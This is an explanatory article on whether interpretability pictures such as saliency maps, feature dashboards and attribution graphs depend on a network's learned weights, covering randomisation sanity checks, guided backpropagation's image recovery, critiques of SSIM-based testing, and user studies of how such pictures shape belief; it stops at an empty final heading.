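# Pictures of neural network internals: whether they depend on the network, and how they shape belief

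## What the pictures show and how their effect on belief is measured

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the network's design and the procedure by which it learns, and that procedure determines the steps. People therefore specify how models learn but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Interpretability is the effort to find out what a model has learned. Much of this work produces pictures, such as a heatmap laid over an X-ray, a page of text snippets that strongly activate one part of a language model, or a diagram of boxes and arrows that runs from a question to an answer.

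Researchers can settle by experimenting on networks whether a picture of a network's internals depends on the trained network or would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. To find out whether seeing the picture moves people's beliefs further than it should, they need experiments on people, and the results of those depend on what the experimenter chooses to measure.

### Weights, activations and training

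A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple rule, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit receives the numbers 2 and 1, and its weights are 3 and −4, the sum is 6 − 4 = 2, so its activation is 2. Changing only the weights, to −3 and 4, makes the sum −2, so the activation becomes 0. Activations differ from one input to the next, but the weights stay fixed after training.

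Training usually starts from random weights. The training procedure feeds in an example and compares the output with the desired one. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would shrink or enlarge the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that shrinks it. After many of these adjustments, the network sorts photographs or predicts words well, and what it has learned is stored in the weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based their tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on this, reasoning that a method meant to help someone debug a network should be sensitive to the network's weights.

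Randomising a network means replacing its learned weights with random numbers. The network keeps its architecture, meaning the number, kind and arrangement of its layers. It still accepts photographs and produces activations and outputs, though the outputs are worthless. An explanation method can also still produce a picture from it.

### Three kinds of picture

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, usually an image, that marks the parts said to matter for the output. Many methods compute it from the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can point to influential parts of an input without showing how the network represents and uses them across its layers. Viewers take the map to mean that the network based its answer on the bright regions, which is more than even the best map shows.

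The other two kinds of picture concern the inside of the network, and both rely on features. A feature is a unit, or a pattern across many units, that researchers take to stand for a concept. Single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature dashboard is a page about one of these features, showing the inputs on which it is most active, a label and some statistics. A viewer takes the dashboard to mean that this part of the network stands for the concept on the label. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and does not reward readability. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards,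 based on what the inputs that activate it most have in common.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that lead to one output on one prompt, and the estimated effects between them. A viewer takes it to show the steps by which the network reached its answer. Šekrst and Geld retell an example in which the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph has a "Texas" feature on the way to "Austin". They call the graph by itself a hypothesis. The evidence came when the researchers who drew it suppressed the Texas feature in the language model and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

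### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers have often confused how accurate a picture is with how convincing it is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the network's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also calls plausibility "persuasiveness" and adds that an explanation can be persuasive whether or not the network's answer was correct.

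Nobody can tell from a picture alone whether it is faithful, because faithfulness is a relation between a picture and a network. For example, a network that sorts photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe might do well in tests only because the farm put ripe tomatoes in blue crates and unripe ones in white, and the network learned to use the crate. A heatmap that highlights the red skin of a ripe tomato would convince most people, but it would be wrong about this network. One that highlights the rim of the crate would be accurate, even though it looks like a malfunction. If a second network, trained on better photographs, did use the skin, the same heatmap of the skin would be faithful to that network.

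Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the network they would not need the explanation. Asking people how good an explanation is therefore measures its plausibility. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful account of the reasons. They prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no verdict, since every explanation simplifies and every method will therefore fail somewhere. Their advice has had mixed success, and Barez and colleagues write in 2026 that researchers still often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous tests.

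### The logic of a null comparison

Even if looking at a picture cannot establish that it is faithful, a comparison can rule some pictures out. A null comparison compares the picture with one from a case where the thing to be explained is known to be absent. If the picture is meant to explain what a network has learned, the natural choice is a randomised network. Running the same method on the trained and randomised networks is called a randomisation test.

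The reasoning is the ordinary logic of evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a picture, the relevant quantity is the ratio

P(picture | the network learned something) ÷ P(picture | the network learned nothing).

If the method gives the same picture either way, the ratio is 1, and someone who reasons correctly stays as confident as before. Such a picture cannot be evidence of what the network learned, even if it is striking or marks the right part of the photograph.

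Adebayo and colleagues use a simple linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, to show an explanation that depends on the model. The explanation is the gradient, (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes it. They contrast this with an edge detector, which marks sharp boundaries in an image. It uses no network or training data, yet its output looks a lot like some saliency maps. When they randomised the weights of real image classifiers, the maps from some popular methods changed little, which made those methods more like the edge detector than the gradient.

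The meaning of the comparison depends on what the experimenter removes. Replacing the trained weights with random ones removes everything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a version that removes less, in which they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise its examples, but it does not learn how images relate to their true labels. Their example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the shuffle, it did not explain anything about the link between a scan and the correct diagnosis.

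Failing a randomisation test is evidence against a picture's faithfulness, but passing isn't enough to establish it. A method that fed a network's weights into a random-number generator and printed the resulting speckle would give a new picture for every network, so it would easily pass the test while explaining nothing. Passing removes one reason for doubt, but faithfulness needs further evidence, such as the swap of Texas for California.

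### Four ways to measure belief

The most common way to measure a picture's effect on people is to ask how credible they find it or how much they trust it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students used a five-point scale to respond to the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." This wording mixes judgments of the explanation and the classification, since a student who can see that the network has labelled a picture correctly may agree whatever the heatmap looks like. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal asked more directly about the explanation, on a seven-point scale: "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" They told participants to judge the reasons regardless of whether the answer was right. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, both ratings measure plausibility.

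One measure of behaviour is agreement, or how often participants' own decisions match the network's answer after they have seen it with an explanation. More agreement is good when the network is right and bad when it is wrong, so the count means little unless researchers separate the two cases. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's decisions in both cases. Even if a picture helps people make better decisions, that doesn't show that it reflects how the network decided. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heatmaps over text highlight random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, because the nicer-looking heatmaps go with the correct answers, even though the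 highlights would be unrelated to how the network reached them.

Researchers measure self-rated understanding by asking people whether they now know how the network works. The answers are subject to what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their grasp of complicated things such as bicycles and tides, then lower the estimate once they have to explain them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), where 40 supervised participants and 107 crowd workers read explanations of a loan-risk model. Participants' sense of understanding fell when someone examined it. One suspected cause of the illusion is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the whole works, so pictures made of named parts may encourage it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants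 best understood the stated content of the explanations they found easy, but those explanations also misled them most about what was left unstated.

Forward simulation tests participants' understanding of a model instead of asking for their opinion. Participants use an explanation to predict the model's output, and the researcher scores the predictions. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) writes the model's output for an input x as ŷ = f(x) and the person's prediction as y̌ = f_user(x, g), where g is the explanation. The closer y̌ is to ŷ, the better the person's mental model of f.

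Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Participants first saw 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Any gain must therefore come from the explanations or, as Hase and Bansal allow, from chance differences between rounds. The test inputs differed from the explained ones, so no explanation could reveal an answer. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer. Across five explanation methods, two kinds of data and 2,166 responses, this test and a variant with altered inputs gave clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. The largest of these was a gain of about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of 71%, on tables of personal data. It came from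 LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted formula to the model's behaviour around one input.

### Why the measures disagree

The same explanations can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted who would be right. On the text data, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which they acknowledge leaves room for a modest link. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) tested three saliency methods on 166 graduates in information technology, who estimated how often an image classifier was right about a class of images. Trust in the maps was nearly identical for every method, between 3.3 and 3.4 out of 5. But the estimates missed the true accuracy by an average of 18 points with Grad-CAM, which colours broad regions, 20 with Guided Backpropagation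 and 21 with LIME. Guided Backpropagation, whose maps resemble line drawings, still scored best on four of seven mathematical measures of quality. It was also one of the methods that failed the randomisation test in 2018.

The gap between reported and actual understanding is easiest to see where the truth is known in advance. Baer and colleagues made artificial curves with a peak or a valley hidden in them and invented an AI that classified the curves by that feature alone. They shifted the heatmap so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch, and showed each of 200 participants one version. Accuracy at predicting the AI fell from 69% with perfect heatmaps to 52.5% with the worst. Guessing would give 50%. The share who said they understood how the AI works fell from 59% to 37%, so more than a third of the people with the worst heatmaps still reported understanding it,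 although their group predicted it barely better than chance. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the measures capture different things. Ratings record people's impressions of the picture, agreement depends on what they already think of the answer, and self-rated understanding depends on how they judge themselves. The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes explanations that improved people's predictions but had no significant effect on how much they felt they understood.

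Forward simulation comes closest to testing what an explanation is for, but it is not a pure measure of understanding. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' perfect-heatmap group who got at least 80% right, only 12 could name the feature that the AI used. *Rules or Weights?* notes that a person's predictions may also match the explanation's approximation of the model instead of the model itself. A viewer who perfectly understands an unfaithful picture will therefore predict the model's behavior incorrectly.

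### How far belief ought to move

Judging whether a picture moves belief too far requires a standard for how far it should. If a picture looks the same for a trained and a randomised network, it should not change beliefs about what the network learned, and any gain in confidence over people who saw no picture is excess. If the picture does depend on the network, a viewer's confidence should be about as high as the accuracy of their predictions supports. People who say they understand a model but predict its behaviour no better than chance are overconfident, however faithful the picture was.

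A picture can therefore depend on the trained network and still make it seem better than it is. A picture that doesn't depend on the weights does little harm if it leaves the reader's beliefs unchanged. Such readers may not be rare. Kares and colleagues cite a review that includes studies comparing explanations with either no explanation or randomly generated placebos. Only about half of those studies found that the explanations raised trust.

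## Saliency maps that survive the randomising of the network

By 2018 researchers had many methods for making saliency maps, and they often chose between them by how good the maps looked on photographs. Adebayo and colleagues found in their randomisation tests that this was a poor guide. The noisy maps from the simplest method changed drastically, as they should. Some of the cleanest-looking maps hardly changed, and others still showed the outline of the object although their values were no longer related to those in the original maps. These differences come from how each method calculates its maps.

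### Formulas for the maps

An image classifier gives each class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Let x be the list of an image's pixel values and S(x) the score of one class. A saliency method computes a map E(x) with one number for each pixel. The simplest map is the gradient, the sensitivity of the score to each pixel:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which starts at the score and works back through the layers to the image, multiplying by the weights along the way. The result usually looks noisy for photographs.

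Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's own value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the map's entries are w₁x₁, w₂x₂ and so on, so they add up to the score. A pixel with the value zero gets zero in the map, whatever the network has learned.

The gradient only describes tiny changes, so it can miss a pixel's importance where the score has levelled off. Suppose an image has a single pixel and the score is S(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although a dark pixel would have brought the score down from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, usually all zeros, to x:

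E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from there to x = 2. Its average is 0.5, so integrated gradients assigns the pixel 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. In a linear model the gradient is w everywhere, so integrated gradients gives (x − x̄) ⊙ w. The conference version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper has (x − x̄) ⊙ w/2, which is a mistake because the entries would add up to only half the difference between S(x) and S(x̄). Halving every entry doesn't change how a map looks once software has rescaled its brightness.

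SmoothGrad makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise gᵢ to each copy and averages the gradients, which removes much of the speckle:

E(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂S(x + gᵢ)/∂x

Guided backpropagation alters backpropagation itself. Most image classifiers use the rule that turns negative sums into zero, called ReLU. Let f be a unit's activation and R the gradient that arrives at the unit from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on if f > 0 and otherwise passes on zero, because a tiny change to the inputs of an inactive unit has no effect. Guided backpropagation adds a condition:

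passed on = R if f > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

For an active unit with R = −3, ordinary backpropagation passes on −3 and guided backpropagation passes on 0. Guided backpropagation therefore removes negative influences at every layer, and the resulting map looks like a clean line drawing.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and computes an activation at every position. The activations of filter k form a coarse grid Aᵏ with Z positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid and uses the averages αₖ as weights in a sum of the grids:

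αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

E = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap that looks like a soft blob when stretched to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail.

### Removing the training in stages

In the cascading test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layer, which produces the class scores, and computed the maps. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no learned weights remained. The network's answers become useless as soon as the top layer is random, so a map that explains those answers should change at the first step. In the layer-by-layer test, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to see which layers a map depends on.

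They mainly tested Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its top five predictions included the right class for 93.9% of test images. They randomised its weights in 17 blocks. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which contains images of clothing. A convolutional network classified 99.2% of new digits correctly, and a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, classified 98.7% correctly. The results were the same whether the random weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

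They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two of them use Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by value and compares the rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are reversed. One version uses the signed values of the maps and the other uses absolute values, which ignore minus signs. For photographs they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and a measure that counts the edges running in each direction in each part of a map and correlates the counts. To see how unrelated maps score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so a high score does mean that two maps have something in common.

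### Which maps changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps of a photograph of a bird changed drastically once the top layer was randomised, and they stayed different as the randomisation moved down to lower layers. The SmoothGrad map also changed a great deal, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook that goes through the example method by method, points out that it turns into a noisy drawing of the edges and never becomes pure noise. A map's appearance can evidently depend on both the weights and the photograph.

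Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed and still showed a crisp bird. The most troubling example in the paper involves a medical network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps before and after randomising all of the network's weights, and described the two maps as "virtually indistinguishable".

These results later needed a correction. One of the conference's reviewers had noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps of Adebayo and colleagues looked the same as the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel. That should be impossible, because guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the bird example, the Grad-CAM map was zero in the top left corner, but the product was not. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, then reported maps that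 differed from the published ones and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept both kinds of guided map identical while the randomisation moved through the early layers.

Adebayo and colleagues have since withdrawn the claim that guided backpropagation is completely insensitive to the weights. Randomising the upper layers still does not change the map, but randomising the lower layers distorts it. Even the map from a fully randomised network looks very much like the input image, and they consider their overall findings unchanged. The correction does not cover the X-ray, so it is unclear whether that pair of maps would still look identical.

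Even the corrected result counts against these maps. Lower layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and upper layers combine these patterns into classes. A map that stays the same when the upper layers are randomised therefore cannot explain why the network chose "bird" over "dog". Sixt and colleagues draw the same conclusion about maps that stay the same when only the last layer is randomised, since that layer produces the final prediction.

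### How minus signs change the verdict

Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to judge, because the result depends on whether the comparison takes account of sign. The bird remained visible in their maps throughout the cascade, and the maps stayed similar to the originals by SSIM, the edge tallies and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

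A row of eight pixels is enough to reproduce this. Let x = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), a light stroke on a dark background. Suppose that the gradient at the four light pixels is 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.8 in the trained network, and 0.4, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.3 in the randomised one. The dark pixels get zero in either case, so gradient times input gives:

- trained: (0, 0, 0.9, −0.5, 0.3, −0.8, 0, 0)
- randomised: (0, 0, 0.4, 0.8, −0.9, −0.3, 0, 0)

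The signed rank correlation between these maps is exactly 0. Taking absolute values raises it to 0.76, because both maps then have four bright pixels in the middle and dark ones on either side. The two gradients are unrelated, and the agreement comes entirely from the stroke in the image.

Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the two products still resembled each other because the photograph dominated both. They concluded that methods in this family could be returning mostly the input when the gradient is noisy, as it tends to be. The effect is strongest for images like the MNIST digits, where most pixels are exactly zero. A reviewer doubted that it would be as strong for photographs, and objected to any method that treats zero specially, since black is as much a colour as grey or white.

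How a map looks depends on whether the researcher displays the sign of its values. An absolute-value display shows how strongly each pixel counted but not whether it counted for or against the class, and the trained and randomised maps then both show a bird. A display with red for positive values and blue for negative ones keeps the sign, and its colours change when the network is randomised. However, a reader normally has only one map, with no randomised version for comparison, and can still recognise a bird speckled in red and blue.

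Whether integrated gradients fails the test therefore depends on how the map is used. If the map is read as a record of which pixels counted for the class and which against, it does depend on the weights. But people usually want a heatmap to show the region that mattered, and the map can show much the same region for a network that has learned nothing.

### Training on shuffled labels

In the shuffled-label version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST until the networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, though they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then computed maps for the same test images from these networks and from networks trained on the correct labels.

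The methods divided much as before. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs, and the shape of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst relying on visual inspection could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

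This test is less clear-cut than randomising the weights. A reviewer pointed out that the features that help a network to memorise an image might also help to classify it, in which case a good method could give similar maps for both networks. The reviewer still expected some difference between them.

### Edges without learning

Adebayo and colleagues traced the outlines in these maps to convolution. They analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that fall on that pixel at positions where the unit is active. Across an evenly lit area, all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is uniform. Near an edge, some units switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

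The same thing happens in one dimension, where it is easy to check by hand. Take the signal (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2), which has a single edge between its fourth and fifth values, and the arbitrary filter (−1, −0.5, 1.2). Each position from 2 to 7 has a window of three values that lies inside the signal:

| Position | Values in the window | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
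| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 2, 2, 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The output is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, and only positions 4 and 5 contribute to it. Position 4 adds the weights −1, −0.5 and 1.2 to the gradient at the third, fourth and fifth values. Position 5 adds the same weights one place further right. Where they overlap, the weights add up to −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 and 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the gradient is:

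(0, 0, −1, −1.5, 0.7, 1.2, 0, 0)

A heatmap of these numbers would be blank except for a band around the edge. The filter is untrained and has no connection with any class. Other arbitrary filters give different heatmaps. Reversing the signs of all three weights makes the flat stretches active instead, and on a longer signal the gradient is then 0.3 everywhere except around the edge. With a filter that has only positive weights, the heatmap doesn't show the edge, because every position is active.

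One reviewer objected that edges in such a map may not be a failure of the method, since the network does combine edge detection with a sum. The objection is correct about faithfulness, because the gradient accurately describes how the output of this small network would change with its input. But the network has learned nothing, so an outline in the map is no evidence of learning. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such maps can contain information about a network's architecture, and they recommend using them only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

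To compare real saliency maps with edge detection, they also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. The results from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full photograph. Resemblance to an edge drawing proves little by itself, because a well-trained network also uses edges, as another reviewer noted. But it does explain why the maps are so persuasive. The edges in a photograph often outline the object the network identified, and a viewer who knows the network's answer can easily mistake that outline for what led the network to it.

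### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

The one-filter example shows how an outline can appear, but guided backpropagation produces much more detail. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained this detail in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They started with a network that has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. Its weights are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved that, if N is large, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain.

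The argument concerns one small patch of the image at a time. Let y be the patch, w₁, w₂, … the filters, and vᵢ the weight with which filter i at that patch counts towards the class score. Apart from a scaling factor, the contribution of the patch to the map is:

Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ

The term 1[wᵢ·y > 0] is 1 if filter i is active on the patch and 0 otherwise. Random filters point in all directions equally often, and the active ones are those that point more towards y than away from it. When the active filters are added, their components perpendicular to y cancel and their components along y accumulate, so the sum points in the direction of y and looks like the patch. The factor max(vᵢ, 0), which comes from the extra condition in guided backpropagation, ensures that no filter is subtracted. Choosing another class changes the individual vᵢ but hardly affects the total, because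 the vᵢ for every class come from the same distribution.

With the ordinary gradient, vᵢ keeps its sign. About half of the active filters then count negatively, so the contributions along y cancel as well, and Nie and colleagues proved that the map approaches random noise. The gradient could still mark an edge in the one-filter network because every position there adds to the output with a weight of +1, so nothing cancels as it does in larger random networks.

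The number of filters needed for the recovery depends on the patch size. For colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues tested the role of patches with a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise from a random network in which each of 4,096 hidden units connects to the whole image. Even with 70,000 such units and a smaller image, the cat was less clear than with a convolutional network of 64 filters.

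Training does change these maps. In VGG-16, an image classifier with many layers, guided backpropagation recovered every fine detail of the cat photograph when the weights were random, but left out part of the background when they were trained. Trained filters in the early layers respond mainly to patches with edges or other particular patterns, so the map omits the remaining patches. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. When they randomised only the fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16, the map stayed almost the same, which agrees with the corrected results of the cascading test.

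Their theorem covers random networks. For trained ones they rely on approximations and on observations of VGG-16, but their experiments support the extension. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching from one class to another changed guided backpropagation maps far less than gradient maps. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed and so was less useful for finding out why the network had made the mistake, even though it was cleaner.

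### The same fault in other methods

Other methods behave like guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test on a larger group of methods that replace the gradient with other rules. One of these is layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score into shares of "relevance" and passes them back from layer to layer. Several of its variants, and most of the other methods in the group, gave nearly the same map (SSIM close to 1) after the upper layers of VGG-16 were randomised. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, also found that a whole class of such methods was insensitive to the upper layers of VGG-16.

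Many of these methods produce maps that survive randomising because they pass back only positive shares of relevance. Suppose that every layer has a left and a right unit. A left unit sends 70% of its relevance to the left unit below and 30% to the right one, while a right unit sends 40% to the left and 60% to the right. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the left, and an explanation of "dog" with all of it on the right. After one layer, the left-right split is 70:30 for "cat" and 40:60 for "dog". After four layers, it is about 57.5:42.5 for "cat" and 56.7:43.3 for "dog", so the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of matrices without negative entries converge in this way under fairly general conditions. The upper layers can then change little except the overall strength of the map. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it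 lets positive and negative shares influence each other.

Sixt and colleagues also suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed. First, nobody knows what the correct map would be, so when a map looks odd, it is easy to blame the network. Second, each image in the standard collections contains only one class of object, so a map that highlights the main object whatever the class will look right nearly every time. A photograph with both a cat and a dog reveals the problem. In their example, layer-wise relevance propagation gave virtually the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

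Researchers still use the cascading test on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier called HiT, reports little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. Passing the test is not enough to show this. The test is also disputed. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), its results depend on the task and the data, and guided backpropagation passes on some specially constructed tasks. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modified versions to deal with noise and with biases in the similarity measures.

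## Objections to the randomisation test

Critics say the randomisation test fails some methods whose maps are accurate and passes some whose maps are worthless. They object to how researchers run the test and interpret the scores, but few reject the idea behind it, that an explanation of a network should depend on the network's weights.

### Shared black pixels

The dispute began when a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that trained and random networks gave similar maps. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, so two maps of the same digit share hundreds of zeros. These shared zeros raise the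 rank correlation between the maps when the comparison ignores minus signs. In a simulation with two lists of random positive numbers, each with as many entries as an MNIST image has pixels, setting the same half of the positions to zero in both lists raised the correlation above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly excluded black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the top layer was randomised, then levelled off at around 0.4. The remaining correlation also comes from the image. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives maps with an average correlation of 0.42.

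The critics did not claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy, only that the test had not shown it to be untrustworthy. They also conceded that people look at the picture and not at the numbers. Their own display stretched every map to full brightness, which hid that the values sum to almost zero once the network is random. The longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, addressed these concerns.

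### Why noise scores well

A method that generated new random noise each time, without using the network or the photograph, would pass the test with an excellent score, because no two of its maps would resemble each other.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, traced this problem to the formula for structural similarity (SSIM). For matching patches of two maps A and B, it is:

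SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ is a patch's average, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so the second fraction is close to zero if C₂ is small. Binder and colleagues proved that zero covariance gives the lowest possible expected score when the averages are fixed and no covariance is negative.

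Running the speckle method twice on the same network would show that its output is random, but a partly noisy method is harder to detect. Suppose a map is the sum of an edge drawing with variance 1, which doesn't depend on the weights, and fresh noise with variance v. The covariance between the trained and randomised maps is then 1, and each map has variance 1 + v. If the two maps have equal means and the constants in SSIM are negligible, their SSIM is 1/(1 + v). The method clearly fails without noise, when the score is 1, but appears to pass with v = 9, when the score is 0.1, although the noise has only made the map worse.

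The same network and image always give the same gradient map, so real gradient maps are not random in this sense. But in deep ReLU networks the gradient varies so erratically that its values behave statistically like noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomising from the noisiness of the method. The good scores of gradient maps are therefore weaker evidence for the method than they first appeared.

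### What randomising leaves intact

The cascading test randomises the network from the top layer down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. If these layers do not respond to a stretch of water in a photograph, the layers above cannot respond to it either, and an accurate map should leave the water blank whether the upper layers are trained or random. Binder and colleagues randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth five times and made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps still marked the outline of a fish and the fingers holding it as important, and water and grass as unimportant.

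Large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a single unit with random weights. Suppose the unit receives equally many large and small activations, and every large one is at least ten times any small one. If the large ones make a positive contribution in total, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most about 3%. With a hundred small activations for every large one, the limit rises to 25%. For whole networks, Binder and colleagues rely on examples such as the fish.

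Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, randomising one late layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones and barely changed the map. This was the correct result, since the output had largely stayed the same. However, this example randomises only one layer. The cascading test starts with the layer that produces the class scores, and Hedström and colleagues found that this step immediately reduced accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

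These arguments justify some resemblance between the maps. But the upper layers inherit the same information for every class, so that information can only help explain which parts of a photograph the network responds to at all.

Randomising the layers from the bottom up destroys the inherited pattern first. Hedström and colleagues tried this on two ImageNet classifiers, and every method did better on the test than in the usual order. The pictures from guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, changed more. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

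### A rival test with the opposite result

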